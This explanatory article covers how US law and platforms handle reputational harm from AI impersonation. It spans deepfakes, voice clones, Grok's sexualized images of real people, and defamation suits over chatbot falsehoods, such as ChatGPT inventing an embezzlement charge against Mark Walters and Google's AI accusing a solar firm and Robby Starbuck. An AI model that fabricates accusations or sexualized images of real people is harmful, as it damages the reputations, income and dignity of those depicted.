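# How law and platforms define and remedy reputational harm from AI-generated impersonation

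## What AI-generated impersonation is and whom it affects

AI-generated impersonation is AI-generated content that is presented as, or mistaken for, the words, face, voice or work of a real person or organization. Examples are a video of a politician giving a speech she never gave, a song in a famous singer's voice that the singer never recorded, and a chatbot's answer that credits a newspaper with an article its reporters never wrote. Journalists usually call the realistic images, video and audio "deepfakes". Several recent US laws instead use "digital replica" for a realistic computer-generated version of an identifiable person's voice or visual likeness.

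Impersonation is much older than AI, and people have doctored photographs and recordings for about as long as either has existed. The main change is that AI has made impersonation easier. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri et al., 2026), a study of the harms of voice cloning, describes software that can copy a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech, and some of the tools it lists are open source. The target, meaning the person or organization imitated, usually did not use the AI system and was not asked for permission.

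### Face, voice, name and style

An AI system can imitate four different things about a target, and courts treat them quite differently.

AI-generated impersonation can use a person's face or voice, or a name or mark. A user can ask an image model for a new picture of a real person, or for an altered version of a photograph that she posted herself. A cloned voice can read out any text, so it is useful for telephone fraud, and it can also be used in place of someone who speaks or sings for a living. Impersonation by name or mark (a trademark, meaning a word, logo or other sign that identifies whose product something is) doesn't need to be realistic. A typed sentence with a professor's name after it is enough, or a made-up headline credited to a newspaper.

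Style is the manner of a painter, novelist or musician, which an audience may recognize even when the work doesn't include the artist's face or name. US law protects style less than a face, voice or name, so an artist generally has a case only if the imitator also used something else. Imitators often do, as when a fake track uploaded under a star's name copies both the star's voice and musical style.

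### A request, a feature or an accident

In most of the familiar cases, a user deliberately imitates someone. Sharma and colleagues describe a high school athletic director who used voice cloning to fabricate racist remarks by the principal. Such a user has a motive, uses a general tool for a purpose its makers may not have intended, and is the natural person to sue if the target can find them.

Sometimes the developer builds and advertises the capability. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images and video, and a flood of sexual deepfakes of real people followed on Musk's social network X, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. Because users had to request the deepfakes, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". That defence is harder to make for a product like Grammarly's Expert Review, which itself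 attached the names of real writers to AI-generated editing advice.

AI can also impersonate people without anyone asking it to. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive who held a fellowship at the European publisher Mediahuis, relied on AI in his writing without checking its output. According to Columbia Journalism Review, this produced invented quotations from eight real commentators, academics and journalists, supposedly taken from the magazine's issue on the future of journalism. None of the eight had appeared in that issue. One of them, who wrote the magazine's account, had never said the words attributed to her anywhere, as far as she could tell. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch. Many legal claims depend on what a defendant knew or intended, and in this case no one seems to have intended to misquote anybody.

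Organizations meet the same problem when chatbots answer questions about the news, and several US newspapers have sued over articles that chatbots invented in their names. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Sourcing problems include crediting a broadcaster with a false claim it never made, but also more ordinary faults, so the rate of actual impersonation is well below 31%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers and the other three in under 25%. Developers have since replaced these 2025 versions, but the errors are unlikely to have disappeared. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard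 journal *Misinformation Review* on AI "hallucinations" (confident false output), cites studies finding that even the best tools produce some false content however people use them. A filter that refuses requests to imitate someone doesn't prevent these errors, because the user hasn't asked for an imitation.

### Who the targets are

Celebrities and politicians get most of the attention. Walker (2026) reports in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that candidates in the 2026 US election campaign turned to lawyers over AI-made attack ads. Companies are targets too. In *Is This Real?* (September 2026), the law firm Wiley Rein warns clients that outsiders may use AI to impersonate a company, its executives or its staff, and that the company's own synthetic marketing may infringe someone else's rights.

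Nobody has a good count of the people impersonated. The most official figures available cover people who report internet crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the yearly tally from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams account for $632 million of that, and the FBI says such scams use fake videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. Frauds on businesses, in which the criminal typically poses as a company officer and asks for a wire transfer, account for another $30 million. "Distress" calls that mimic a relative in trouble account for over $5 million.

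But the people who complain to the FBI are the ones who lost money, so the total leaves out the celebrity whose cloned face was used to sell the fake investment. It also includes plenty of fraud that imitates no real person, such as romance scams with invented profiles and chatbot-written messages. On the other hand, the FBI thinks many victims never realize that AI was involved, and points out that investment scams of all kinds cost over $8 billion. That is plausible, but the gap between $632 million and $8 billion is not evidence for it, since a good part of the remainder may have involved no AI.

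One record company's figure is closer to a count of targets. In March 2026 Sony Music disclosed that it had asked streaming services to remove more than 135,000 songs that it alleges fraudsters made with AI to impersonate its artists, reportedly including Beyoncé, Queen and Harry Styles. About 60,000 of those came in the preceding year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music has targeted 135,000+ deepfakes of its artists’ music for removal* (2026), which drew on the BBC's reporting. Sony has an interest in the number being large, but it also believes it has found only a fraction of the fakes, which seems likely. The figure counts songs rather than artists, and a single star may account for thousands.

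Sony has staff who look for fakes and contacts at the services that carry them, but most people have neither. Sharma and colleagues collected 569 incidents from public databases and 1,067 reports directly from people in the United States, including voice actors, internet personalities, political staff and members of the general public. They argue that a star such as Scarlett Johansson can call on lawyers and cooperative platforms, while a little-known voice actor or influencer often cannot, and that attackers have reason to prefer people who are useful to imitate and poorly equipped to resist. The direct reports came only from people who had an incident to report, so they are much better evidence of the variety of harm than of its frequency.

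### The parties, and the contract the target is not in

Besides the target, a dispute usually involves the user who asks for the imitation, the developer that makes or runs the model, and the host, which is the service where the result appears.

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, filed a complaint in a California federal court on 18 November 2026. She alleges, but has not yet proved, that several X accounts replied to a photograph of her in a fur coat and hijab by asking Grok for sexualized versions, and that Grok posted them, some with the hijab removed. She also alleges that when she reported the images, X at first hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), the defendants are X, as the host, and the xAI companies, as the developer, but not the users who requested the images.

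Terms of service are contracts between users, developers and hosts. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) are typical. Google forbids its users to illegally impersonate or defame others, and reserves the right to take down their content or close their accounts if they do. A person whom a user defames ordinarily can't sue to enforce these terms, because a contract gives rights only to those who made it. Courts make an exception for third-party beneficiaries, who are outsiders to whom the parties meant to give a right of their own. Google excludes this exception by stating that its terms "don't create any legal rights for other people or organisations", even where those people benefit.

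So the company decides whether to enforce its rule against impersonation. In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man for breach of its terms, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Any damages for that breach would go to xAI. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) describes the suit as one of the first by an AI company against a user over explicit material.

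A target who never agreed to a platform's terms should not be bound by their restrictions. Google's terms, for example, limit its liability to $200 or a year's fees, whichever is greater, and send all disputes to courts in one California county. Whether such restrictions apply is less clear when the target has an account. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over Grok images of her, and xAI countersued. According to Fortune (2026), she argues that X's terms do not cover her claim because it concerns images other people made of her, not her own use of the platform. She also opposes moving the case to Texas.

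Courts have not settled where such cases will be heard. In San José, four people suing over sexualized Grok images opposed xAI's request to move their proposed class action to Texas (KQED, 2026). In July 2026, a New York federal judge refused to delay the transfer of one woman's Grok case to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). In September, a California federal judge refused to send a proposed class action to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

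Without a contract, the target needs a law that protects her from strangers. The oldest source of such protection is tort law, which lets people sue for wrongs such as defamation and negligence whether or not they ever had dealings with the person they are suing. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that another plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, has sued xAI for negligence, product defects, public nuisance and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. Trademark law protects names and logos, so it is mainly useful to organizations and to individuals whose names work something like a brand.

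The remaining source is statutes written specifically for synthetic media, and there are more every year. In *Is This Real?*, Wiley Rein describes US states adopting laws that impose civil and criminal liability for certain AI-generated replicas. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) surveyed 409 measures against false or harmful online content around the world and counted 71 from 2025, compared with 11 from 2016. The newer measures more often address specific harms such as deepfakes and give victims a remedy. The survey excludes laws below the national level, so the US state laws are in addition to these.

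### How a claim moves through a US court

Al-Khatahtbeh's suit began, as civil suits do, with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) sets out what she says happened and which laws she thinks the defendant broke. Nobody has tested her claims at that point.

Defendants usually begin with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the plaintiff would not be entitled to anything even if all the events in the complaint happened. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true when deciding the motion, so a plaintiff who survives it has shown only that the law might provide a remedy if she can prove them. Many of the early US rulings on AI impersonation come from this stage, including the one on two voice actors' claims in Lehrman v. Lovo, and headlines tend to report them as victories.

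If the case goes on, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, in which the judge decides a claim without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about any important fact. A summary judgment for the target carries far more weight than a ruling that lets the complaint proceed, because it rests on evidence. Anything still in dispute goes to trial unless the parties settle.

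What the target can win comes in a few forms:

- An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, for instance to take down a video. A judge can grant a preliminary one within weeks if the plaintiff is likely to win and would suffer harm that money could not repair in the meantime. It binds the defendant and those acting with him, so a copy on some unrelated site stays where it is.
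- Actual damages are money for a loss that the target proves. This is harder than it sounds. A school principal would have to show what the fake recording cost him, in salary, say, or in medical bills.
- Statutory damages are sums that a statute fixes in advance, payable without proof of the loss. US copyright law, for example, ordinarily allows between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed. They matter a good deal to a target whose injury is real but has no obvious price.

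Finally, the United States has federal law, which applies nationwide and includes the main trademark statute, and state law, which varies by state. Defamation and the right of publicity (a person's right to control commercial use of her name, image, voice or likeness) come mostly from state law, so two people with identical fakes of themselves online can have different rights depending on where they live. State law can apply even in federal court, where judges regularly hear state-law claims, often because the plaintiff and the defendant come from different states.

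## What counts as harm and how far it has been measured

A judge who awards damages for an impersonation has to decide what the injury was. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about this and have offered four main accounts: others think worse of the target, the target loses control of her identity, she loses income, or the fake deceives its audience. A remedy based on one of these accounts can leave a target with nothing when her injury is of another kind.

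### Four accounts of the harm

The most familiar account of the harm is reputational. People see the fake, think worse of the target and act on it, so that an employer suspends a principal or voters desert a candidate. On this account, the harm can continue after people stop believing the fake, because the bad impression can remain, just as neighbours may go on avoiding a man after a jury has acquitted him.

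According to the control account, using a person's face or voice without permission wrongs her even if it fools nobody. We deal with other people largely through our faces and voices, so whoever can make another person's face speak has taken over part of how she presents herself. Kirkpatrick's *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) describes several versions of this account, including the view of philosophers Story and Jenkins that people have a right not to have others tamper with their social identity.

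On the income account, the harm is the money that the target would otherwise have earned. A voice actor can lose work to a clone of her own voice, and the owner of something famous can also lose income through overexposure. Buccafusco, Heald and Bu, in *Testing Tarnishment in Trademark and Copyright Law*, cite William Landes and Richard Posner's argument that if anyone could put Mickey Mouse in a book or film, the public would tire of him, conflicting portrayals would blur his image, and his value might plummet. A singer whose cloned voice turned up in thousands of songs could have the same problem, even if every listener knew that the songs were fakes.

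On the deception account, the main victims are the viewers, who vote on the basis of a fabricated speech or send money to someone impersonating a chief executive. Kirkpatrick summarizes a broader version of this argument by the philosopher Regina Rini. Recordings keep people honest because they can expose lies, and they lose that power once anyone can fake one. This harms the public even if a particular fake fools no one, and it helps politicians who claim that a genuine recording is AI-generated.

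### Where the accounts come apart

A supporter might make a fake video of a candidate wading into a flood to rescue a child. Such flattering fakes are common. According to Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, researchers who analysed a Purdue University database found that most political deepfakes were not meant to mislead, and that many were meant to boost the politician. If harm means damage to reputation, the candidate has no complaint, at least until someone exposes the video and voters suspect her campaign of making it. She hasn't lost income either, whereas an actor shown praising a watch would have lost the fee he could have charged. But the video deceives its viewers and uses her face without permission.

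A clear label should end the deception and, in theory, the reputational harm, but the experiments below suggest that it ends only part of that harm. It protects income much less, since a fan who wants another song in a star's voice may be happy with a labelled imitation. If the harm is the loss of control over one's own voice or likeness, a label changes little.

The third case is a fake of someone the audience has never heard of, such as a clip in which a shop assistant seems to confess to theft. The clip can harm her even though strangers had no opinion of her to lower and advertisers wouldn't pay for her face. It is now all those strangers know about her, and one of them may be her next employer. An unknown voice actor can also lose income, because she makes her living from her voice without being famous for it. The control account applies to unknown people exactly as it does to celebrities,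 which I think is its main attraction.

### A right against algorithmic conscription

Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that a deepfake can wrong a person without harming her. He borrows a case from Carl Öhman in which a man uses photographs a woman posted online to make a pornographic deepfake of her. In the example, she can never find out and nobody else can ever see it. Her reputation, feelings and income are unaffected, but Kirkpatrick thinks most people would still say the man had wronged her.

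Kirkpatrick compares the deepfake to a forged cheque. A owes B £50 and intends to pay. B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for £50, and cashes it. B gets only what A owed him, but he has still wronged A, because only A had the authority to write that cheque. Similarly, Kirkpatrick argues, only the person herself has the authority to issue a performance by her own face or voice. He calls the violation "algorithmic conscription", in which someone uses her biometric features (the measurable traits of her face and voice) as raw material to generate acts she never chose to perform.

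Under Kirkpatrick's argument, a deepfake that copies, frame for frame, a scene that a pornographic actor really filmed and released would still wrong the actor, although it gives viewers no false information about what he has done. Labeling the deepfake doesn't remove the wrong, because an admitted forgery is still a forgery. There is no such wrong when the person consents, so Kirkpatrick doesn't object to software that restores the voice of a patient with a degenerative illness or makes a willing film star look younger.

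The best objection is that the argument would also condemn common, accepted uses of people's images. People show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, paint a celebrity from a press picture, or draw a rude cartoon of a politician, all without permission, and few of us think they wrong anybody. Kirkpatrick replies that these people only depict the subject, whereas a deepfake simulates her. A painter interprets her through his own skill, and the painting doesn't purport to be something she did.

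This reply confuses how an image was made with what it purports to be. A mimic who phones a radio station as the prime minister processes no biometric data, but he falsely attributes words to the prime minister just as a voice clone would. An AI caricature made from photographs does process such data, but nobody mistakes it for something the politician did. If the wrong lies in the false performance, a label should matter more than Kirkpatrick allows, because a cheque marked "A did not sign this" is hardly a forgery. If the wrong lies in processing the data, it is hard to see why an AI caricature is worse than a drawn one.

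Kirkpatrick also concedes a "genuine intuition stalemate" with readers who see nothing wrong in the private deepfake, and addresses his explanation to readers who think it is wrong. For them it is a good explanation, but it covers fewer targets than one might expect. A newspaper has no biometric features, and the commentators whom an AI tool misquoted in Vandermeersch's articles lost control of their names, not their biometric features. To cover these targets, Kirkpatrick would have to rely on his more general idea that each of us has an interest in being the sole author of what we seem to do.

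### Whether fakes lower opinion of the person shown

The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* notes that much of the writing on deepfakes is guesswork about what they might do. Experiments have begun to measure their effects, and show that people think worse of a politician after watching a damaging deepfake of her, even when they don't believe it, though the effect may not last long.

The best evidence comes from *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues. According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, the team recruited over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and surveyed them three times within a week in 2021. Some watched a genuine political address, while others watched a fake in which either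 Nancy Pelosi sympathized with the Capitol rioters or Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat, attacked immigrants.

Viewers in both countries found the fakes far less believable than the real speeches, but their opinion of the politician still fell. The drop was largest among supporters, because opponents already had a low opinion of the politician. Americans who saw the fake twice thought even worse of Pelosi, though they didn't find it any more believable the second time. By the end of the week, most of the damage had faded in both countries.

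It is uncertain how far that recovery would carry over to real life. Participants in an experiment can forget the clip, whereas a fake in circulation may resurface with new commentary. Viewers could also draw on what they already knew of Pelosi and Buma from their long public careers. The team used voice actors for the fakes, and observant viewers could hear something unnatural.

Hameleers and his colleagues chose statements that were wildly out of character, and an earlier experiment suggests why this matters. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) tested 1,187 people in the same two countries with deepfakes in which a prominent Democrat said something plausible or implausible. Participants found the plausible version much more credible, but the implausible one did more damage to the politician. So a forger doesn't have to be believed to hurt someone, and might do more harm with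 an implausible lie than a plausible one.

PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes research in which Gillian Murphy and her colleagues had an undergraduate with no special training make the most convincing political deepfakes he could with publicly available tools. The deepfakes could fool voters, but perhaps no better than the same misinformation in plain text.

### Warnings, labels and corrections

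Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a warning undoes the effect of a deepfake video. They ran three experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance. In the first two, participants watched a deepfake of a fictional council official, John Carter, admitting on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a warning that this particular video was one. A control group in the first two experiments watched a version with noise over the incriminating words.

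The table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty and explained this by pointing to the video.

| Experiment | Participants | Fake, no warning | Fake, general warning | Fake, specific warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | 175 | – | – | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2 (bribe) | 275 | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3 (eating meat) | 223 | 87.5% | – | 56.0% | – |

In the second experiment, the specific warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect, by my calculation. Average ratings of Carter's guilt, on a scale from −3 to +3, were 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with the specific warning and −0.29 in the control group. The remaining difference between warned viewers and the control group was still substantial, at 0.60 standard deviations in the second experiment and 0.96 in the first. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers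 generally call a difference of 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain this. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants said they thought the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

The study's obvious weakness is that Carter is fictional. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that participants may have treated the video as part of a story, as filmgoers do when they judge a character guilty while knowing the film is fiction. Viewers might be more careful if they learned that a video of a real official was fake. On the other hand, participants knew nothing else about Carter, and strangers who see a fake of a private person are in the same position.

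Warnings can also discredit genuine videos. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning on a genuine video of Carter's confession, the share of participants who judged him guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A false warning could therefore help people deny things they really did. The general warning lowered ratings of guilt without making participants more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend that platforms avoid general warnings because they breed distrust of all video.

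Corrections have done no better for the target. In the experiments on Pelosi and Buma, some participants read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the fake. The fact-check made them believe the fake even less, but Petrova reports that it didn't restore their opinion of the politician. General tips on spotting false news did almost nothing.

It is hard even to get people to remember which videos are fake. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), participants judged videos from two collections, were told the correct answer for each one, and then judged the same videos again. Their accuracy rose only from 63% to 68% on one collection and from 60% to 68% on the other. About a fifth of all judgments were wrong both times, and nearly a fifth of the initially correct answers became wrong. Participants were also overconfident.

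A label can help only if people see it. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that an average of 24% of people surveyed in nine countries remembered seeing an AI label in the previous week. The others may have seen unlabeled AI content, missed the labels, or seen little AI content that week.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports a recent experiment in which participants watched a deepfake witness accuse another person, not shown in the video, of a crime. Giving viewers reasons to distrust the witness did not make a warning more effective. The accused person in such a video has a clear reputational injury, but she has no claim under Kirkpatrick's argument because nobody has used her face or voice.

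### Whom audiences blame for AI errors

Organizations face a different risk, that readers will blame them for stories a chatbot invents in their name. In the EBU and BBC study, Gemini gave a faulty answer when asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Ponsford (2025) reports in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* that Gemini cited a satirical segment on Radio France as its source and linked to a video from The Telegraph. A reader could easily have concluded that Radio France had reported a joke as news.

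The BBC also surveyed 2,000 UK adults about who should answer for such mistakes. Of these, 36% said AI providers should ensure accuracy, and 31% said the government or regulators should set the rules. Another question found that 23% thought news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even when the AI made the error. When the question was worded differently, 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible. The gap suggests that the wording matters a lot and that many people have no settled view. As a more direct measure, the EBU and BBC report that 42% would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors.

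These are answers to hypothetical questions. Someone who says that an error would lower her trust in the BBC may never notice one, or may notice it and blame the chatbot. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) concludes that such errors endanger public trust, and they probably don't help it. But the EBU's journalists measured errors in answers and did not track whether readers who came across them went on to trust the broadcasters less.

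### Laboratory tests of tarnishment

US trademark law protects famous marks against tarnishment, which is harm to a mark's reputation from being associated with something unsavoury. Buccafusco and colleagues tested this in 2016 with posters for pornographic versions of well-known films. In their first experiment, 1,260 people looked at pairs of films and chose which one a cinema should show to make the most money. Some had earlier seen a poster such as *Bi-Tanic*. If pornography tarnishes, people who had seen that poster should have picked *Titanic* less often.

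They picked the targeted films slightly more often, 57.6% of the time, compared with 55.2% for people who had seen no such poster and 53.3% for people who had seen the ordinary poster twice. The targeted film was not chosen significantly less often in any of the ten pairs. A second experiment, with 931 people whose politics roughly matched those of the country, found no tarnishment of the films themselves. The share of participants choosing a sequel to the targeted film fell from 47.2% to 44.7%, which could easily be chance. Only the "very socially conservative" showed a clear drop, choosing the targeted sequels 53% of the time without the pornographic posters and 41% after them. That is a small subgroup in a study with many comparisons, so the result should be tested again before anyone relies on it.

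Later work had similar results. Jake Linford, Justin Sevier and Allyson Willis ran two experiments that associated famous marks with sex, drugs or sacrilege, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship. For most marks, the drug-related material had the opposite effect to what the theory predicts.

A fake video can damage Pelosi while *Bi-Tanic* leaves *Titanic* unharmed, probably because the video shows her apparently doing something bad, whereas nobody thinks the makers of *Titanic* produced *Bi-Tanic*. If so, we can learn most from these experiments about obvious parodies and much less about AI output that attributes something false to an organization. The experiments also used suggestive posters, not explicit ones, and films that millions of people already liked. Courts may want evidence from the actual market in any case, and Getty Images failed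 to produce it when it alleged harm to its marks in its UK suit against Stability AI.

### What nobody has measured

The biggest gap in the evidence is on lasting harm to private people. The experiments used either politicians with long records or fictional people, and the researchers who followed viewers over time did so for a week. This is partly because it would be unethical to show a shop assistant's neighbours a fake confession and wait to see whether she lost her job. Researchers could follow real targets for several years and compare them with similar people who were not impersonated, but I know of no such study. Sharma and colleagues sorted their incidents of voice cloning into 82 kinds of risk, which helps show what can go wrong but not how long the damage lasts.

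Income is almost as poorly covered. No experiment here measured whether voice cloning takes work from the person whose voice is copied, or how much a target loses in licensing fees once free imitations are available. None tested how people react when a flattering fake is exposed. An individual target will usually have to prove lost income from her own contracts and cancelled bookings, which will be very difficult if she had no contracts or bookings before the fake appeared.

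## Defamation and false light

Defamation law protects reputation and covers AI-generated content without any new statute. The claimant must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about her to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and that the statement damaged her. States word these requirements differently. Written or recorded defamation is called libel, and spoken defamation is called slander. These rules work well against someone like the athletic director who made it appear that a principal had made racist remarks, but less well against a chatbot's mistake, because nobody chose the words.

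### Whether a fake states a fact

Insults, jokes and pure opinions are not defamatory, because they don't assert anything that could be false. A fake video can make a false assertion even without words, because viewers usually take a video as a record of something that happened. The same question arose with doctored photographs. In Kiesau v. Bantz (2004), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a libel verdict for a deputy sheriff whose colleague had altered a photograph so that she seemed to be exposing her breasts.

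Invented speech can defame too. The US Supreme Court explained in Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991) that a made-up quotation can injure someone through the claim it contains or by making them seem unpleasant for having said it. The fake of Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the Capitol rioters hurt her because it made her seem to hold that view.

Context can defeat a defamation claim. Hustler Magazine v. Falwell (1988) concerned a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to recall drunken sex with his mother. He lost on libel because the jury thought no reasonable reader would take it as fact. An obviously satirical AI video should get the same treatment, and so should a realistic one with a clear label. But in a study by Clark and Lewandowsky, many viewers who were warned that a specific video was fake still held it against the person shown, so the law may treat a labeled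 fake as harmless when it isn't. The label also doesn't protect anyone who crops it out and reposts the video, because that person is making a new statement to a new audience.

A chatbot's standing notice that it can make mistakes is a much weaker warning, because readers can't tell from it which sentence is wrong. Courts disagree about how much weight to give such notices.

### Publication, fault and damage

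A statement counts as published once one person other than the target receives it. This is easy to prove for a video on X but difficult for a chatbot's answers, which go privately to one user at a time. A target who questions the chatbot herself learns what answers others might be getting, but she still has to find someone else who received the falsehood.

The statement must also be about the plaintiff, which can be unclear when a system confuses two people. *Libel by Chatbot* (Browning, 2026) surveys several cases, including that of Jeffery Battle, who sued Microsoft because Bing had mixed up his biography with that of a convicted terrorist with almost the same name.

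A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court created this rule for public officials in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), to protect public debate, and later extended it to public figures. The evidence of actual malice must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil claims.

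Someone who makes a deepfake of a politician taking a bribe knows it is false, so a politician who can identify the maker can usually prove actual malice. When a chatbot makes an error, the target has to look for fault among the people who built or ran the system. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that this isn't new because defamation has never required a human author. He cites a Georgia libel case over a phone book that printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear".

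Many states presume damage when someone is falsely accused of something especially serious, such as a crime, sexual misconduct or incompetence at their job. Lawyers call such accusations defamation per se. In those states, the shop assistant in a fake confession to theft could recover damages without proving that anyone had refused to hire her. Tennessee requires proof of injury, although humiliation or emotional distress is enough. On matters of public concern, the Supreme Court allows presumed damages only if the claimant proves actual malice.

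### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had filed against Washington State's attorney general. When he pasted in passages from the complaint, ChatGPT summarized them accurately, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). He then gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint. ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT first answered that it couldn't open the link, and produced an invented summary only after further requests. In that summary, the foundation had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and never published it.

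Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but on May 19, 2025 she granted OpenAI summary judgment on several independent grounds. Goldman (2025) quotes her order at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

Cason held that the answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as "actual facts". Riehl knew that this version of ChatGPT had no information from after the lawsuit began, he had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings, and he had received "flat-out fictional responses" before. Much of this reasoning depends on Riehl's own knowledge and experience. A homeowner who reads an AI summary while choosing a contractor has seen fewer warnings and has less reason to check.

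Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would sometimes invent things. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut an expert's testimony that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce errors. Cason also found that he was a public figure, because his show reaches 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment, and that there was no actual malice.

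Finally, Walters had admitted under oath that the answer did him no harm. He couldn't claim punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the claimant, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak to teach us much. He does worry that nobody can win one of these cases if general disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim. He also worries that if courts measure care by industry practice, a leading company like OpenAI will in effect set its own standard. Cason's decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and a claimant with real losses and a competent expert could get a different result even in Georgia.

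### Stronger claims against Google and Meta

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, suffered losses. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the contractor's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued the company. Wolf River and four of its officers blame AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, and allege that none of the linked pages contained the accusation.

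Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court. If Wolf River can prove its account, it will have shown that readers believed the statement and acted on it. It would still have to prove fault and overcome any defence Google raises under Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two AI companies. He sued Meta in April 2025 over claims by its AI that he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the Capitol. That August, the two sides announced a settlement under which Starbuck would advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

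Robert Starbuck's suit against Google produced the main US ruling in a target's favour. He complains of 22 statements from August to October 2025, including that he had raped a minor, shot a man in the leg and abused an ex-wife who does not exist. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused in July 2026 to dismiss the case. Google had relied on Walters, but she pointed out that Cason had ruled in that case after both sides had gathered evidence. Adams had no evidence of which disclaimers had appeared to which users. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test Google drew from Walters, does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

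Starbuck agrees, for now, that he is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. Unlike Walters, he had complained before any of the 22 statements were made. He complained publicly to Google in 2023 and 2024, and his letters reached its legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. If the letters identified the false claims and the responsible staff did nothing, a jury could find that they knew the claims were false. Adams has not seen the letters, and Starbuck must eventually show that the particular people responsible for the output had that knowledge.

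Other parts of his case are much weaker. Starbuck relies on the output of Google's AI to allege that 2,843,917 users received false statements about him and that Google deliberately engineered the AI to damage people like him. Google objected that he can't say the AI habitually produces falsehoods and then trust it on these points. Adams let both allegations stand because a Delaware complaint needs only to be possibly true, whereas federal courts require it to be plausible. A chatbot's description of its own records or design is poor evidence, and Starbuck will need Google's documents to support it. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss but lost 16 months later.

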